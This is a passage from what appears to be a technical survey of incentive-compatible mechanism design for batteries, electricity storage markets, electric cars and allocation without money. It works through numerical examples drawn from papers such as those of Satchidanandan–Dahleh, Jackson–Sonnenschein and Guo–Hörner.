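| Added for rent | 0.36 + 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Total surplus | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| Buyer's gain after rent | 0.46 | 0.54 |

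Buying twice is efficient, but the buyer does better by waiting. If round 0 were the only round, the buyer would buy, since the unit is worth 1 and the virtual cost is 0.72. It waits because a sale raises the impulse response above 0.5. If the response stayed at 0.5 and the actual costs were the same, buying twice would bring the buyer 0.64, and it would not wait. With the larger response, the buyer purchases in round 0 only from owners whose first cost is below one third, compared with one half if there were only one round.

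The buyer therefore has to plan all its purchases together, as it does when it minimises total cost, but using virtual costs instead of actual costs. If selling *weakened* the link between an owner's first cost and its later ones, the adjustment would be reversed, and the buyer would have a reason to buy early. This might happen if owners who sold always recharged fully from the grid overnight, while those who held their charge did not.

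Draining also rules out some of the tools described above. Strong and ex post monotonicity both require that allocations have no effect on how types change, so the buyer must use one of the more general conditions or integral monotonicity itself. The stronger form of payoff equivalence may also fail when there are several sellers. Pavan, Segal and Toikka prove it only when a seller's new type reveals nothing about the others' types, and that condition fails if a rival's report determines whether A's battery discharges. Equivalence of expected profits at the start still holds, so the formula for the information rent does too.

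The formula applies only when each seller learns a single number per round, drawn from a continuous range. It does not cover an owner whose charge and household needs are both private, because that owner learns two numbers. In the running example, A either needs its unit or does not, and with only two possibilities the buyer has some freedom in how much profit it leaves A.

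## Batteries in device auctions and electricity markets

Engineers have designed many auctions in which phones, cars or grid batteries sell a service that uses up stored energy. Most of the designs below prove truthfulness for a single auction, or assume that competition will keep bids truthful. A mechanism for electric cars comes with a stronger guarantee, but it leaves out any charge that carries over from one day to the next.

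### Auctions for battery-powered devices

A phone with a blocked signal can save power by sending its data through a nearby device, but this uses the helper's battery. In *Emergent Cooperation for Energy-efficient Connectivity via Wireless Power Transfer* (Hurst, Pallaprolu and Mostofi, 2024), the phone pays for this help by beaming power to the helper. Each candidate privately knows the quality of its own connection to the network and reports how much power the phone would have to transmit to make helping worthwhile. The phone ranks the candidates by virtual cost and pays the winner the highest amount it could have asked for and still won. In simulations, having four candidates cut the chance of a failed connection from at least 0.89 to below 0.2. The paper gives the phone's power saving over a baseline scheme as up to 70 per cent in the abstract but 48 per cent in the introduction.

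The proof of truthfulness covers a single request for help. A candidate's type doesn't include its battery level, which is reasonable when the payment is in power, because the helper receives at least as much energy as it spends and so has no less charge for later. With repeated requests, a candidate that expects more of them may have a reason to exaggerate now, because the phone estimates the likely range of reports partly from data it gathered in earlier requests.

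In federated learning, many devices train a shared machine-learning model on their own data and send back only the updated model. In *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2019) choose the devices with a reverse auction. Each winner receives the highest bid at which it would still have won, so honest bidding is best whatever the others bid. The auction takes place once, before training begins, and each bid covers all the rounds, so a device can't revise its bid as its battery runs down. A device's energy cost is the amount of work multiplied by a unit cost that stays the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty.

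Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, hold a new auction among vehicles in every round of training, with payments based on VCG. To keep the mix of data balanced over the whole run, the server multiplies a vehicle's score by a factor β < 1 for each past win. The server's valuation therefore links the rounds, rather than a battery.

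Because of this link, a vehicle can earn more by losing a round. Suppose β is 0.8 and there is only one vehicle, whose data are worth 10 to the server. An ordinary VCG payment gives the vehicle the full value of its data. Its cost is 9 today and will be 2 tomorrow. If it wins both rounds, it makes 10 − 9 = 1 today and 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 tomorrow, a total of 7. If it exaggerates today's cost and loses, it makes nothing today and 10 − 2 = 8 tomorrow. Tan and colleagues argue that vehicles can't easily manipulate the scores because they don't know one another's data or who won earlier rounds, but each vehicle does know how often it has won.

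Crowdsensing auctions, in which phone owners bid to collect data such as noise levels or traffic speeds, usually count battery use as one of several costs. *IncentMe* (2018) calls a mechanism truthful if bidding the real cost is best for a participant whatever the others do, which is a condition on a single bid. *OMG* (2013) accepts or rejects phone owners as they arrive, without knowing who will come later, and also considers false reports about timing. In both cases, an owner who will need the phone that evening can include that need in the real cost, but the buyer then faces the difficulties of running a separate auction in each round.

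Some recent work models the battery itself. In *EH-FedSAG* (2026), a device that takes part in federated learning collects energy from its surroundings, and its charge changes according to

next charge = min{ capacity, charge − energy used + energy collected }.

Each round of training starts with the charge left at the end of the previous one, so this is a transition law in the sense used here. The opportunity cost depends on charge because an idle device with a full battery wastes any energy it collects.

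*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Compatible AI training Under Renewable-Energy Constraints* (2026) reviews designs in which each device's energy budget is private. In one, the buyer offers a menu of contracts, and each device picks the one that suits its budget. In another, the buyer runs a reverse auction and tries to avoid draining the weaker devices. If the energy a device collects is random, a budget it reveals only at the start soon becomes outdated.

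### Bids that depend on charge

Grid batteries sell in much larger markets, where an operator accepts the cheapest bids. In the usual format, a battery owner submits one price for charging and one for discharging. In *Energy Storage State-of-Charge Market Model*, Zheng, Qin and colleagues (2022) consider a real-time market where these prices stay fixed for an hour while the operator chooses among bids every five minutes. A battery that takes four hours to empty can lose a quarter of its charge in that hour. The remaining energy usually becomes more valuable as the charge falls, but the owner can't change the bid until the hour ends.

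One proposed solution is to let the battery's owner submit a separate price for each range of charge, such as 0 to 20 per cent and 20 to 40 per cent. The operator monitors the charge and applies the matching price. The owner is in effect reporting in advance how its costs depend on the charge, which is the part of its type that the operator can see.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with California prices for all of 2016, a small battery that had no effect on prices, and an owner who could predict them perfectly. With one price for each hour, the battery made 87.7 per cent of the highest possible profit, and with five it made 97.3 per cent. The difference was greater when the battery's maximum power, efficiency and wear also depended on its charge. In the most demanding case, the shares were 57.3 and 83.2 per cent. The abstract reports that the new format raises profits by 10 to 56 per cent,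 but the increase based on the paper's tables is 11 to 45 per cent.

The results changed in a model of the New England grid where batteries were large enough to affect prices. The new format increased the savings from storage by about 5 per cent, or roughly $2 million a year. With ten ranges of charge, average prices fell by around 10 per cent and their variability by around 30 per cent. But batteries make money from price differences, so smoother prices can reduce their profits. With less than 500 megawatts of storage, owners made the most profit under the old format.

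Zheng and colleagues assume that owners bid competitively but do not prove that honest bidding is in the owners' interest. An owner can recreate the old format by submitting the same price for every range. Owners of a large share of the storage might prefer to do so, since the old format sometimes earned them more.

Some evidence suggests that California's battery owners already bid above their costs. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) compares their average bids with those that would have been best given the prices that later occurred. Owners asked for much more to discharge, and offered much less to charge, than in these ideal bids. The paper interprets this as a sign that they were holding back supply to raise prices. But owners did not know future prices when they bid, and a cautious owner may also ask for more, so the operator can't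 easily distinguish caution from an attempt to raise prices.

### Bids for charge–discharge cycles

*A Market Mechanism for Truthful Bidding with Energy Storage* (Bansal, You and colleagues, 2021) focuses on a different private cost, the wear from charging and discharging. One deep cycle causes more wear than several shallow ones that move the same amount of energy. An ordinary bid for each hour's power can't represent this cost well, because the wear from discharging at noon depends on what the battery did before and after.

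In their format, owners bid for half-cycles, each of which is one rise or one fall in charge. Suppose a half-cycle of depth ν costs the owner ½bν² in wear, and only the owner knows b. The owner chooses a number β and promises a depth of βθ when the price of depth is θ. Its profit is

βθ² − ½bβ²θ²,

which is highest at β = 1/b, whatever the price. The owner can therefore reveal its true cost without forecasting prices. With b = 20 and θ = 10, it cycles to a depth of 0.5 and makes 2.5. If it claims that b is 25, it cycles to 0.4 and makes 2.4.

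This proof assumes that the owner cannot influence the price. If the false claim raised the price to 11, the owner would cycle to 0.44 and make 2.9, and so would profit from lying. Bansal and colleagues describe price-taking as a benchmark that any good market design should pass. Their simulation uses demand data from New York, with one generator and one storage unit. Cycle-based bids led to a lower total cost and a higher storage profit than ordinary bids. When the operator ignored wear, the storage unit lost money. But the price-taking assumption is hard to defend in a market with a single storage unit.

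The design also avoids a changing hidden state by requiring the battery to end the day with the charge it had at the start. The owner's plans for leftover energy therefore don't matter, and b stays the same throughout.

### When the operator does the planning

*A state-of-charge based formulation for storage participation in electricity markets* (Baldick, 2026) proposes that battery owners submit only a value for the energy left at the end of the day, instead of bids for individual hours. The operator would know each battery's charge, capacity and efficiency, and would plan its use for the whole day. Baldick argues that bids by range of charge still require owners to forecast prices, and that as storage grows, each owner also has to forecast what the others are forecasting. The operator is better placed to make these forecasts because it has all the bids and knows the state of the grid, and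 a direct mechanism has the same advantage.

The value of leftover energy is still private. Baldick's example divides a day into six four-hour intervals. Power comes from free renewables, a thermal plant that can supply up to 100 megawatts at $50 per megawatt-hour, and a battery that holds 800 megawatt-hours. If the battery's owner values leftover energy at $40 per megawatt-hour, the battery sells everything by the end of the day. If the owner values it at $55, the battery keeps 500 megawatt-hours and the thermal plant generates more.

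An owner could exploit this by exaggerating its value. If the true value is $40 but the owner bids $100, the battery again keeps 500 megawatt-hours. In the fifth interval, renewables and the plant at full power cannot meet demand, so the battery sets the price at $101, its bid plus $1 for wear. On the example's figures, the owner gains at least $10,800 and the total cost rises by $4,500. Baldick assumes that competition is usually enough to keep bids honest, but accepts that the operator may need rules to limit market power.

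VCG payments would remove this incentive within a single day's auction. Zheng and colleagues mention a day-ahead design by Fang and colleagues that combines a version of VCG with a value for the energy left at the end of the day. But that value depends on what the owner expects to earn the next day. If each day has its own auction, owners must again forecast their rivals' bids and may gain by draining a rival's battery.

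Operators also revise their plans during the day. An operator might schedule a battery to charge at $40 because it expects a price of $60 in the next interval, but the price turns out to be $35. The new plan doesn't account for the $40 already spent, and the owner bears the loss. *State-of-Charge Targets for Storage Participation in Two-Settlement Markets* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues on the incentive problems that arise when operators plan several intervals ahead but pay only for the current one.

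Operators can compensate sellers whose market income doesn't cover the costs in their bids, but a seller can increase its compensation by exaggerating those costs. In January 2025, the US energy regulator, FERC, accepted rule changes meant to reduce unwarranted payments of this kind to batteries.

### Electric cars that leave early

A parked electric car can store energy for the grid until its owner drives away. Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2020), in *An Efficient and Incentive-Compatible Mechanism for Energy Storage Markets*, design payments for owners who know more than the operator about when they will leave. Before the first day, owners report how likely they are to leave at each possible time. Every morning, they learn when they have to leave that day and report this too. Satchidanandan and Dahleh later generalised this mechanism to other markets.

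Their example has one car and a day with two periods. Customers need one unit of energy in period 2. A generator can produce it in period 1 at no cost or in period 2 at a cost of 2, but the operator must choose the period the day before. If the generator runs in period 1, the car has to store the unit. With probability p, the car has to leave before period 2 and takes the unit with it. The operator then buys a replacement for 11. The unit is worth 1 to the car's owner, so the total cost is 10. If the car stays, the total cost is zero.

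Using the car therefore costs 10p on average, compared with 2 for generating the unit in period 2, so the operator should use the car only if p is below 0.2. Without payments, the owner wants to drive away with the energy.

| True p | What the owner does | Owner's average gain | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Reports 0.21 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.21 | Reports 0.19 and leaves only when it has to | 0.21 | 2.1 |
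| 0.19 | Reports 0.19 and leaves only when it has to | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 0.19 | Reports 0.19 and always leaves early | 1 | 10 |

In the last case, the total cost is five times what it would be if the operator never used the car. The operator can see the car leave but can't tell whether the owner had to go.

### The two-part payment

Satchidanandan and Dahleh's mechanism pays the owner in two parts. The *day-ahead payment* is a VCG payment based on the reported probabilities. It equals everyone else's costs without the car, minus their expected costs with it. If the owner reports a probability r below 0.2, the payment is 2 − 11r, because the others pay 2 without the car and, with it, expect to pay 11 for a replacement on a fraction r of days.

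The *end-of-day settlement* adjusts for the energy that the car takes away. The operator adds the amount it expected the car to take, which is r on average, and subtracts the amount it actually took. An owner who leaves with the unit therefore gains

(2 − 11r) + (r − 1) + 1 = 2 − 10r,

where the final 1 is the value of the energy in the battery. An owner who stays gains (2 − 11r) + r, which is also 2 − 10r. Pretending to leave early therefore brings no extra profit.

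However, the owner would now like to report a very low r. To prevent this, the settlement also includes a penalty if the owner's departures do not fit the reported probabilities. This is the frequency test described earlier, with growing penalties, except that here the permitted difference on day l eventually has to be at least

√(γ ln l / l), with γ greater than ½.

Suppose the true probability of leaving early is 0.1, so an honest owner gains 1 a day. If the owner reports 0.15, it gains only 0.5 a day, and the extra early departures it has to fake bring it nothing. If it reports 0.05, it gains 1.5 a day before penalties, but to pass the test in the long run, it must leave early on only 5 per cent of days. On another 5 per cent, it must stay plugged in although it needs to go. If each missed departure costs the owner more than 10, it loses more than 0.5 a day on average, which outweighs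 the extra 0.5 it gains by misreporting.

The general proof considers the same possibilities.

1. An owner who fails the test again and again suffers unlimited average losses.
2. An owner who claims to leave earlier than it really does makes its car less useful, so its day-ahead payment falls by more than it can gain from any flexibility about when to leave.
3. An owner who claims to leave later than it really does must miss some departures to pass the test. Let α be the largest gap between the true and the reported probability of having left by a given time. The owner misses its departure on at least a share α of days, and its extra payment is at most Kα, where K is a fixed number. The lie doesn't pay if a missed departure costs at least K.

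Honest owners also never lose by taking part in the long run, and the operator achieves the lowest possible average cost.

### In what sense honesty is dominant

Satchidanandan and Dahleh call truthful reporting a dominant strategy. It can be one here because the settlement uses the amount of energy the operator expected a car to take instead of the amount it actually takes. An honest owner's average earnings then depend on the other owners' initial reports, but not on what they do later. The other owners therefore cannot punish an owner for being honest or cause harm by lying inconsistently. Because earnings are averaged over endless days, an owner also has no reason to regret the result of a single day.

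The cost of missing a departure has to be high enough, which in the example means at least 10, five times the cost of generating the unit in period 2. It may be that high for someone who has to get to work, but not for someone going shopping. The operator can't observe this cost, so it has to assume the cost is large.

The guarantee also applies only to long-run averages, so a small lie can go undetected for decades. Suppose an owner tells the lie in the paper's own example, reporting a probability of 0.19 when the true one is 0.21, and leaves only when it has to. Under the two-part payment it gains 0.1 a day, whereas an honest owner would gain nothing. If γ is 1, the smallest permitted margin is still 0.047 after ten years, more than twice the size of the lie. The margin takes about 70 years to fall below 0.02, or over 30 years if γ is close to ½. Apart from some penalties in the first few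 days, which an honest owner might also have to pay, this owner would probably face no penalty for as long as it kept the car. A larger lie would be easier to catch.

In their numerical study, Satchidanandan and Dahleh calculate the lowest possible cost of meeting demand when owners are honest, over a day divided into five periods, with cars that can each store 10 kilowatt-hours. They took the range of generation costs from New England market prices in October 2020. The total cost fell almost in proportion to the number of cars, and fell further when the cars tended to leave later. They add that dishonest owners could push the cost above 6.5 for any number of cars, which would make it better not to use the cars at all. On the study's figures, 6.5 is roughly the cost in dollars of meeting the day's demand from the generator alone. They don't simulate dishonest behaviour or estimate how likely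 it is.

### When today's use affects tomorrow

The model assumes that each car's departure times are independent from one day to the next and follow the same probabilities every day. Satchidanandan and Dahleh explain how to relax the second assumption if there are only a few kinds of day, such as working days and weekends. The operator can run a separate copy of the mechanism for each kind. Owners would then report their probabilities every day, and the operator would test each kind of day separately.

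This doesn't help if the operator's own decisions change the probabilities. In the model, every car starts the day with no energy stored for the operator, so nothing carries over from the day before. Suppose instead that using a car drains its charge, so the owner is more likely to leave early the next day to charge elsewhere. Let p be 0.1 after a day of rest and 0.18 after a day of use.

Both figures are below 0.2, so an operator who plans one day at a time will use the car every day, at an average cost of 1.8. Using it every other day would lower the average to 1.5, because the cost would be 1 on the days when the operator used the car and 2 on the others.

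The owner can't describe this situation with a single probability. If the owner reports 0.1, which is true for a rested car, the operator uses the car daily and the car leaves early on 18 per cent of days. With γ = 1 and the smallest permitted margin, the owner starts to fail the test after about three years, and the growing penalties eventually ruin the owner, who never lied about a departure. If the owner reports 0.18, the owner passes the test, but the operator still uses the car too often.

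Daily reports don't solve the problem either. An owner who truthfully reports 0.18 after each day of use gains 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 a day. If the owner claims 0.25 instead, the operator lets the car rest, and the owner gains 1 the next day, an average of 0.5 a day. To pass the test, the owner has to leave early more often on rest days, but loses nothing by doing so because the car isn't storing energy then. The lie also lowers the total cost in this example, since the operator uses the car every other day. But truthful reporting is no longer the owner's best strategy, so it can't be a dominant one.

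The operator could use pivot payments, which do account for how using a car today affects costs tomorrow and don't need endless repetition or growing penalties. But each owner would then have to expect the others to be honest, which the two-part payment did not require.

### What metering would solve

A meter can show a battery's charge, the energy going in and out, and when a car disconnects. Zheng's and Baldick's designs both rely on the operator knowing the charge, so an owner can't pretend that a full battery is empty or promise energy the battery doesn't have.

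However, the main difficulty may remain. In the running example, everyone already knows A's charge, and a meter would not reveal q, the chance that A will need its unit.

A meter that reveals the battery's charge would still make the buyer's task easier. If the owner's needs can be described by a single number, the earlier formula for a seller's profit can then apply, which it can't when both the charge and the needs are private. The buyer would have to leave the owner some profit, though, because only the owner knows those needs.

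A meter in A's home could also show afterwards whether A used its unit. Over many repetitions, the buyer could compare how often A did so with the probabilities it had reported, much as Satchidanandan and Dahleh do with departure times. But if A had exaggerated q, it could make its reports look accurate by using energy it didn't need, for example by running the heating with the windows open. Each time, it would give up the 5 it could expect to earn by selling the unit in round 2. Metering would therefore make exaggerating q more expensive, but the buyer still couldn't see what the energy was worth to A.

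## Truthful reporting without payments

Some systems operate without payments. Neighbours may agree to relay one another's data for free, and a hospital does not charge patients each time they call a nurse. Without payments, the only way to make honest reporting worthwhile is to let today's report affect what a participant gets in later rounds.

### Report quotas

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proposed limiting how often a participant can make each report. If everyone knows that a battery is low 30 per cent of the time, its owner can report a low battery in only 30 per cent of rounds, and so has a reason to save those reports for when the battery really is low.

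Suppose an owner's device relays a neighbour's data every round unless the owner claims that its battery is low, in which case a mains-powered relay does it at a cost of 5. Relaying costs the owner 2 if the battery is charged and 10 if it is low, and the battery is low with probability 0.3 in each round, independently of other rounds. Ideally the device would relay only when charged, at an average cost of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9. But the owner would claim a low battery every round to avoid the cost of relaying. In a single round, the neighbours can do no better than to ignore the claim and always use the device, which costs 4.4 on average.

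Now suppose the owner can claim a low battery in 3 of 10 rounds. A claim saves the owner 10 when the battery is low and only 2 when it is charged, so the owner uses claims in low-battery rounds first. The battery is low in exactly three rounds with probability 0.27. With probability 0.35 it is low in more than three, and the device sometimes has to relay on a low battery. If it is low in fewer than three rounds, the owner has claims left over and uses them when the battery is charged.

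| Rounds | Claims allowed | Rounds with the wrong allocation | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 4.40 |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% | 3.35 |
| 100 | 30 | 3.6% | 3.05 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1.2% | 2.95 |

Going from 10 rounds to 1,000 cuts the share of mistakes to about a tenth. This fits Jackson and Sonnenschein's general result that linking K decisions limits the loss to at most the order of 1/√K. Better designs can reduce the loss much faster in some problems. Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* gives a richer mechanism for trade between a buyer and a seller, and the mechanism's loss shrinks exponentially as K grows.

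The method also works when several people's reports decide the outcome together. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people choose between two options, and each favours one of them either strongly or weakly. If they disagree, the one who cares more should win, but in a single vote both would claim to care strongly. If they face many such choices and can claim strong feelings on only half of them, each does best to make those claims on the choices they do feel strongly about.

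The proof requires a target rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose someone could gain by swapping two of their reports. The others would still face the same mix of reports, so their average payoffs would not change. A rule with the swap built in would then make one person better off and no one worse off, which is impossible if the target rule is efficient.

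A participant who lies only when the quota forces a lie gets close to the target payoff over many rounds, whatever the others do. Every equilibrium therefore also gives payoffs close to the target. With three or more participants, the mechanism must also check for groups that coordinate their reports, and it replaces suspicious reports with random ones. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound on how many lies the quota can force, but the share of lies still goes to zero over many rounds and the theorem still holds.

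Linking even overcomes the limit that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem places on efficient voluntary trade. However, a seller whose costs are high in every round might want to withdraw. Jackson and Sonnenschein allow this after all reports are in, but only from the whole set of trades, because someone who could withdraw from single trades might lie and then drop the ones that turned out badly. As the number of trades grows, the chance that anyone withdraws goes to zero.

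### When the quota is wrong

More rounds help only if the battery is actually low 30 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 40 per cent, the device will have to relay on a low battery in about one round in ten, however long the arrangement lasts, which adds 0.5 to the average cost. If it is 20 per cent, the owner will use the spare claims to report a low battery when it is charged, which adds 0.3.

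The neighbours can't rely on the owner to give the right figure, because every extra claim saves the owner at least 2. The payments for electric cars described earlier also relied on checking frequencies, but a car owner who announced a worse distribution received a smaller day-ahead payment. Without payments, nothing discourages the owner here from exaggerating.

*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) describes work by Ball and Kattwinkel that bounds how many wrong decisions can result from chance and from a badly set quota. They also show that no other way of linking decisions offers a better guarantee. *Prior-Free Delegation* itself studies a principal who leaves several decisions to a better-informed agent and knows nothing about how the circumstances of those decisions are jointly distributed. If the principal wants the best result in the worst case, linking the decisions brings no gain.

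Occasional audits can replace some of this knowledge. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), a planner who doesn't know the distributions can pay for an audit from time to time. When participants' distributions differ, the planner can't judge one person's honesty from other people's reports, so it has to check each person against their own record.

### Needs that persist

A battery that is low now will probably be low in the next round too. Suppose a low battery stays low with probability 0.86 and a charged one stays charged with probability 0.94. The battery is still low 30 per cent of the time, but low rounds come in long runs, so the owner needs roughly nine times as many rounds for the quota to work equally well. If the battery's state never changes, the quota is worse than always using the device. An owner whose battery is always low is excused only three times in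 ten, and one whose battery is always charged is excused just as often, so the average cost is 4.58, compared with 4.40 if the device is always used.

Guo and Hörner (2020), in *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, derived the best rule for allocating a good to one agent whose value for it follows a two-state Markov chain. The agent always wants the good, but it is worth more than it costs to supply only when the agent's value is high. The planner can commit to a rule and maximises the agent's value minus the supply cost. For example, the good could be an hour at a shared charging point that costs 2.25 to supply and is worth 3 to a car owner when they badly need it and 1 when they don't.

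In their two-round example, which uses these numbers, the owner is equally likely to start with either need. Under a quota of one hour, an owner with a low need today waits and is certain to get the hour tomorrow, but a smaller chance of getting it would be enough to make the owner wait. If needs stay the same with probability 0.6, this owner expects tomorrow's hour to be worth 1.8, so a 56 per cent chance of getting it compensates for giving up an hour worth 1 today. The planner gains by offering only this chance, because tomorrow's hour costs 2.25 and is worth only 1.8 on average.

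| Probability that the need stays the same | Planner's gain from the best quota | Planner's gain from the best rule | Chance of tomorrow's hour after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.07 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | None offered |

If the relationship has no last round, the best rule gives the owner an *entitlement*, a number of consecutive hours that the owner can claim without justifying them. The entitlement falls by one each round, whether or not the owner takes the hour. An owner who passes up the hour receives extra hours at the end of the entitlement, just enough to make an owner with a low need indifferent between taking the hour and waiting. Putting the extra hours at the end is better for the planner because an owner whose need is low now is more likely to have a high need by then.

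Suppose needs are drawn anew each round, with equal probability, and δ is 0.9. An owner entitled to 5 hours who passes one up will have 4.85 in the next round, meaning 4 hours and an 85% chance of a fifth. An owner starting from 10 will have about 10.5, and one starting from 20 will have about 24, because later hours are worth less today and it takes more of them to compensate the owner. Above about 28, no finite number is enough, and an owner who passes up an hour gets every later one.

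Every entitlement eventually reaches one of these extremes. Either it runs out and the owner never gets another hour, or the owner gets every hour regardless of need. The allocation is efficient at first and then becomes permanently inefficient. If the planner sets the initial entitlement optimally, the odds of ending with nothing rather than everything are

[(c − l)/l] / [(h − c)/h],

where h and l are the high and low values and c is the cost. At the charging point the odds are 5 to 1, however patient the owner and planner are.

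Persistent needs make this happen sooner. An owner whose need is low today and will probably be low tomorrow places little value on tomorrow's hour, so the planner has to promise more hours in return for the same sacrifice. An earlier version of the paper, *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015), proves in a continuous-time model that the planner's payoff falls as needs become more persistent, while the owner's may rise or fall. If needs never change, the planner can only supply every hour or none. The harm comes from needs staying the same, not from their being predictable. If they alternated perfectly between high and low, the planner could achieve an efficient result by letting the owner choose between all the odd rounds and all the even ones.

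The best rule improves on a quota most clearly when participants are patient. Guo and Hörner show that, with independent needs, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ) under a quota and to 1 − δ under the best rule. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore cuts the loss to about a tenth under a quota and about a hundredth under the best rule.

Carrasco and Fuchs, in *From Equals to Despots*, find a similar drift to an extreme in groups that repeatedly choose a common action, such as members of a monetary union setting an interest rate. A member with an extreme preference can have more influence now in return for less later. Under the best such arrangement, one member eventually makes all the decisions, even though everyone starts as equals.

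### Persistent types and several participants

When several people have persistent types, they can also use one another's past reports to get around a quota. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) shows this with two colluding sellers who charge a buyer 10 in every round and want whoever has the lower cost to make the sale. Suppose seller 1's cost is 1 or 3, seller 2's is 2 or 4, and each cost stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.9. The quota lets each seller report each of its costs in half the rounds.

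If both sellers report honestly, seller 2 sells in a quarter of rounds and earns an average of 2 a round. Seller 2 can earn more by ignoring its own cost and reporting 2 whenever seller 1 reported 3 in the previous round. Seller 1's cost is then probably still 3, so seller 2 sells in 45 per cent of rounds and earns an average of 3.15 a round. This strategy, a contingent deviation, uses each report exactly as often as the quota allows, and it reduces an honest seller 1's profit by about a fifth.

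Escobar and Toikka prevent it by testing *conditional* frequencies. The mechanism groups rounds by what everyone reported in the previous round and what the other sellers report now, then checks within each group whether a seller's reports match its transition law. For example, if sellers 1 and 2 reported 3 and 4 in the previous round and seller 1 reports 3 now, seller 2 should report 2 about 10 per cent of the time. If a seller fails the test, the mechanism replaces its later reports with random ones that follow the transition law.

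An honest seller is very likely to pass the test, whatever the other seller does, and it faces roughly the same mix of reports as it would if the other were honest. It can therefore secure almost its target profit by telling the truth, and all equilibria of the mechanism are close to efficient when the participants are patient. Restarting the test at regular intervals keeps expected payoffs near the target forever. As in the balanced team mechanism, the participants can also do without an outside enforcer by punishing anyone who does not carry out the chosen action.

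This does not contradict Guo and Hörner's finding that efficiency falls over time. They look for the best rule at a given level of patience, and the efficiency loss they find also disappears as δ approaches 1. But the patience needed for Escobar and Toikka's result may be extreme. Their proof lets reported frequencies differ from true ones by a margin, set so that an honest participant has at most a chosen probability of ever exceeding it. If that probability is 5 per cent, the margin is 0.52 after 100 observations in a group, which would allow almost any lie, and still 0.07 after 10,000. A tighter test might exist, but the theorem doesn't show that a few hundred rounds would be enough.

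Escobar and Toikka also assume that allocations do not affect how types change. They expect that the result could be extended to cases where allocations do, such as a draining battery, but they do not prove it. The result fails if types never change.

### Artificial currencies

Participants can bid with credits that have no value outside the auction, spending many in one round and few in another. *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) describes a version in which each participant starts with credits in proportion to a fair share of the resource. The highest bidder in each round gets the resource and pays its bid in credits.

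*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) reports a guarantee that Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer proved for this auction. A participant's *ideal utility* is what it would get from having the resource in its best rounds, up to its fair share. A participant that bids a fixed amount in those rounds can expect at least half of its ideal utility, whatever the others do.

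To see why, suppose an owner with a 30 per cent share has 300 of the 1,000 credits in a 1,000-round auction, and bids 2 credits in each of the roughly 300 rounds when its need is greatest. It has enough credits to win 150 times. The others have 700 credits, so at 2 credits a round they can block it in at most 350 rounds. If needs are independent from round to round, the others can't predict when the owner will bid, so they block only about 35 per cent of its bids. That leaves about 195 rounds it could win, more than the 150 its credits cover.

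Unlike the pivot mechanism's guarantee, this kind holds even if rivals are dishonest or don't act sensibly. It protects individuals but does not ensure that the resource goes to whoever needs it most. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* points out that no single set of fair shares keeps the total loss small for every possible distribution of needs.

Other designs aim for efficiency by imitating a mechanism with payments. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) describes the general procedure. In each round, the planner runs the paid mechanism but charges credits instead of money. Once a participant's balance might not cover the next payment, the planner treats their reports as zero. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) notes that Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer can convert any paid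 mechanism's efficiency guarantee this way, with a total error that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. However, *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) points out that the Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer method requires the planner to know every participant's value distribution exactly. The planner needs these distributions to set the budgets, so a wrong distribution causes the same kind of problem as a wrong quota.

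A fixed stock of credits also suits only a relationship whose length is known in advance. When allocations continue indefinitely, many designs keep the total number of credits constant by redistributing the credits spent in each round among the participants.

Most of this work assumes that needs are drawn again each round. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* is closer to the battery problem, because each participant has a private queue of jobs, which carry over between rounds and may expire. Participants report how many high-value jobs they have, and each can secure a fraction of its ideal utility no matter how the others behave.

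### What money would add

A price of 2.25 an hour would solve the whole problem at the charging point. The owner would take an hour only when it was worth 3, in every round and however persistent the need was, and the planner would not have to know how often needs arise. Without the price, the planner has to waste some hours, or refuse some that are worth supplying, to get the owner to report truthfully.

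A planner who could pay the owner but not charge it would benefit only sometimes. Guo and Hörner show that a planner who counts such payments as a cost will use them only if c − l is greater than l. Payments are worth making here, because supplying an hour to an owner with a low need wastes 1.25, and that owner would give it up for 1. If an hour cost 1.8 to supply, the waste would be only 0.8, and the planner would do better to waste the occasional hour than to pay.

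Money also allows comparisons between people. How participants spend credits shows which rounds matter most to each of them, but not who has the greater need. If one household needs power for medical equipment and another for a games console, equal credit budgets give them equal influence.

It is also harder to keep a promise about later rounds than to make a payment on the spot. Once an owner's entitlement runs out, both the owner and the planner would be better off starting again. An owner who expects a restart has less reason to give up an hour today, so the planner must be able to commit to never restarting.

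There also have to be later rounds. The running example ends after round 2, so a buyer who can't pay has nothing to offer A in return for discharging, and A will keep its unit whatever q is.

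## What the results assume

The payment rules described so far assume that the buyer knows how types change and keeps its promises, and that each seller's costs depend only on what that seller knows. They also assume that sellers can pay whatever they owe, and that sellers hide information but not actions. Real buyers can seldom count on all of this, and some results weaken much less than others when an assumption fails.

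### A wrong battery model

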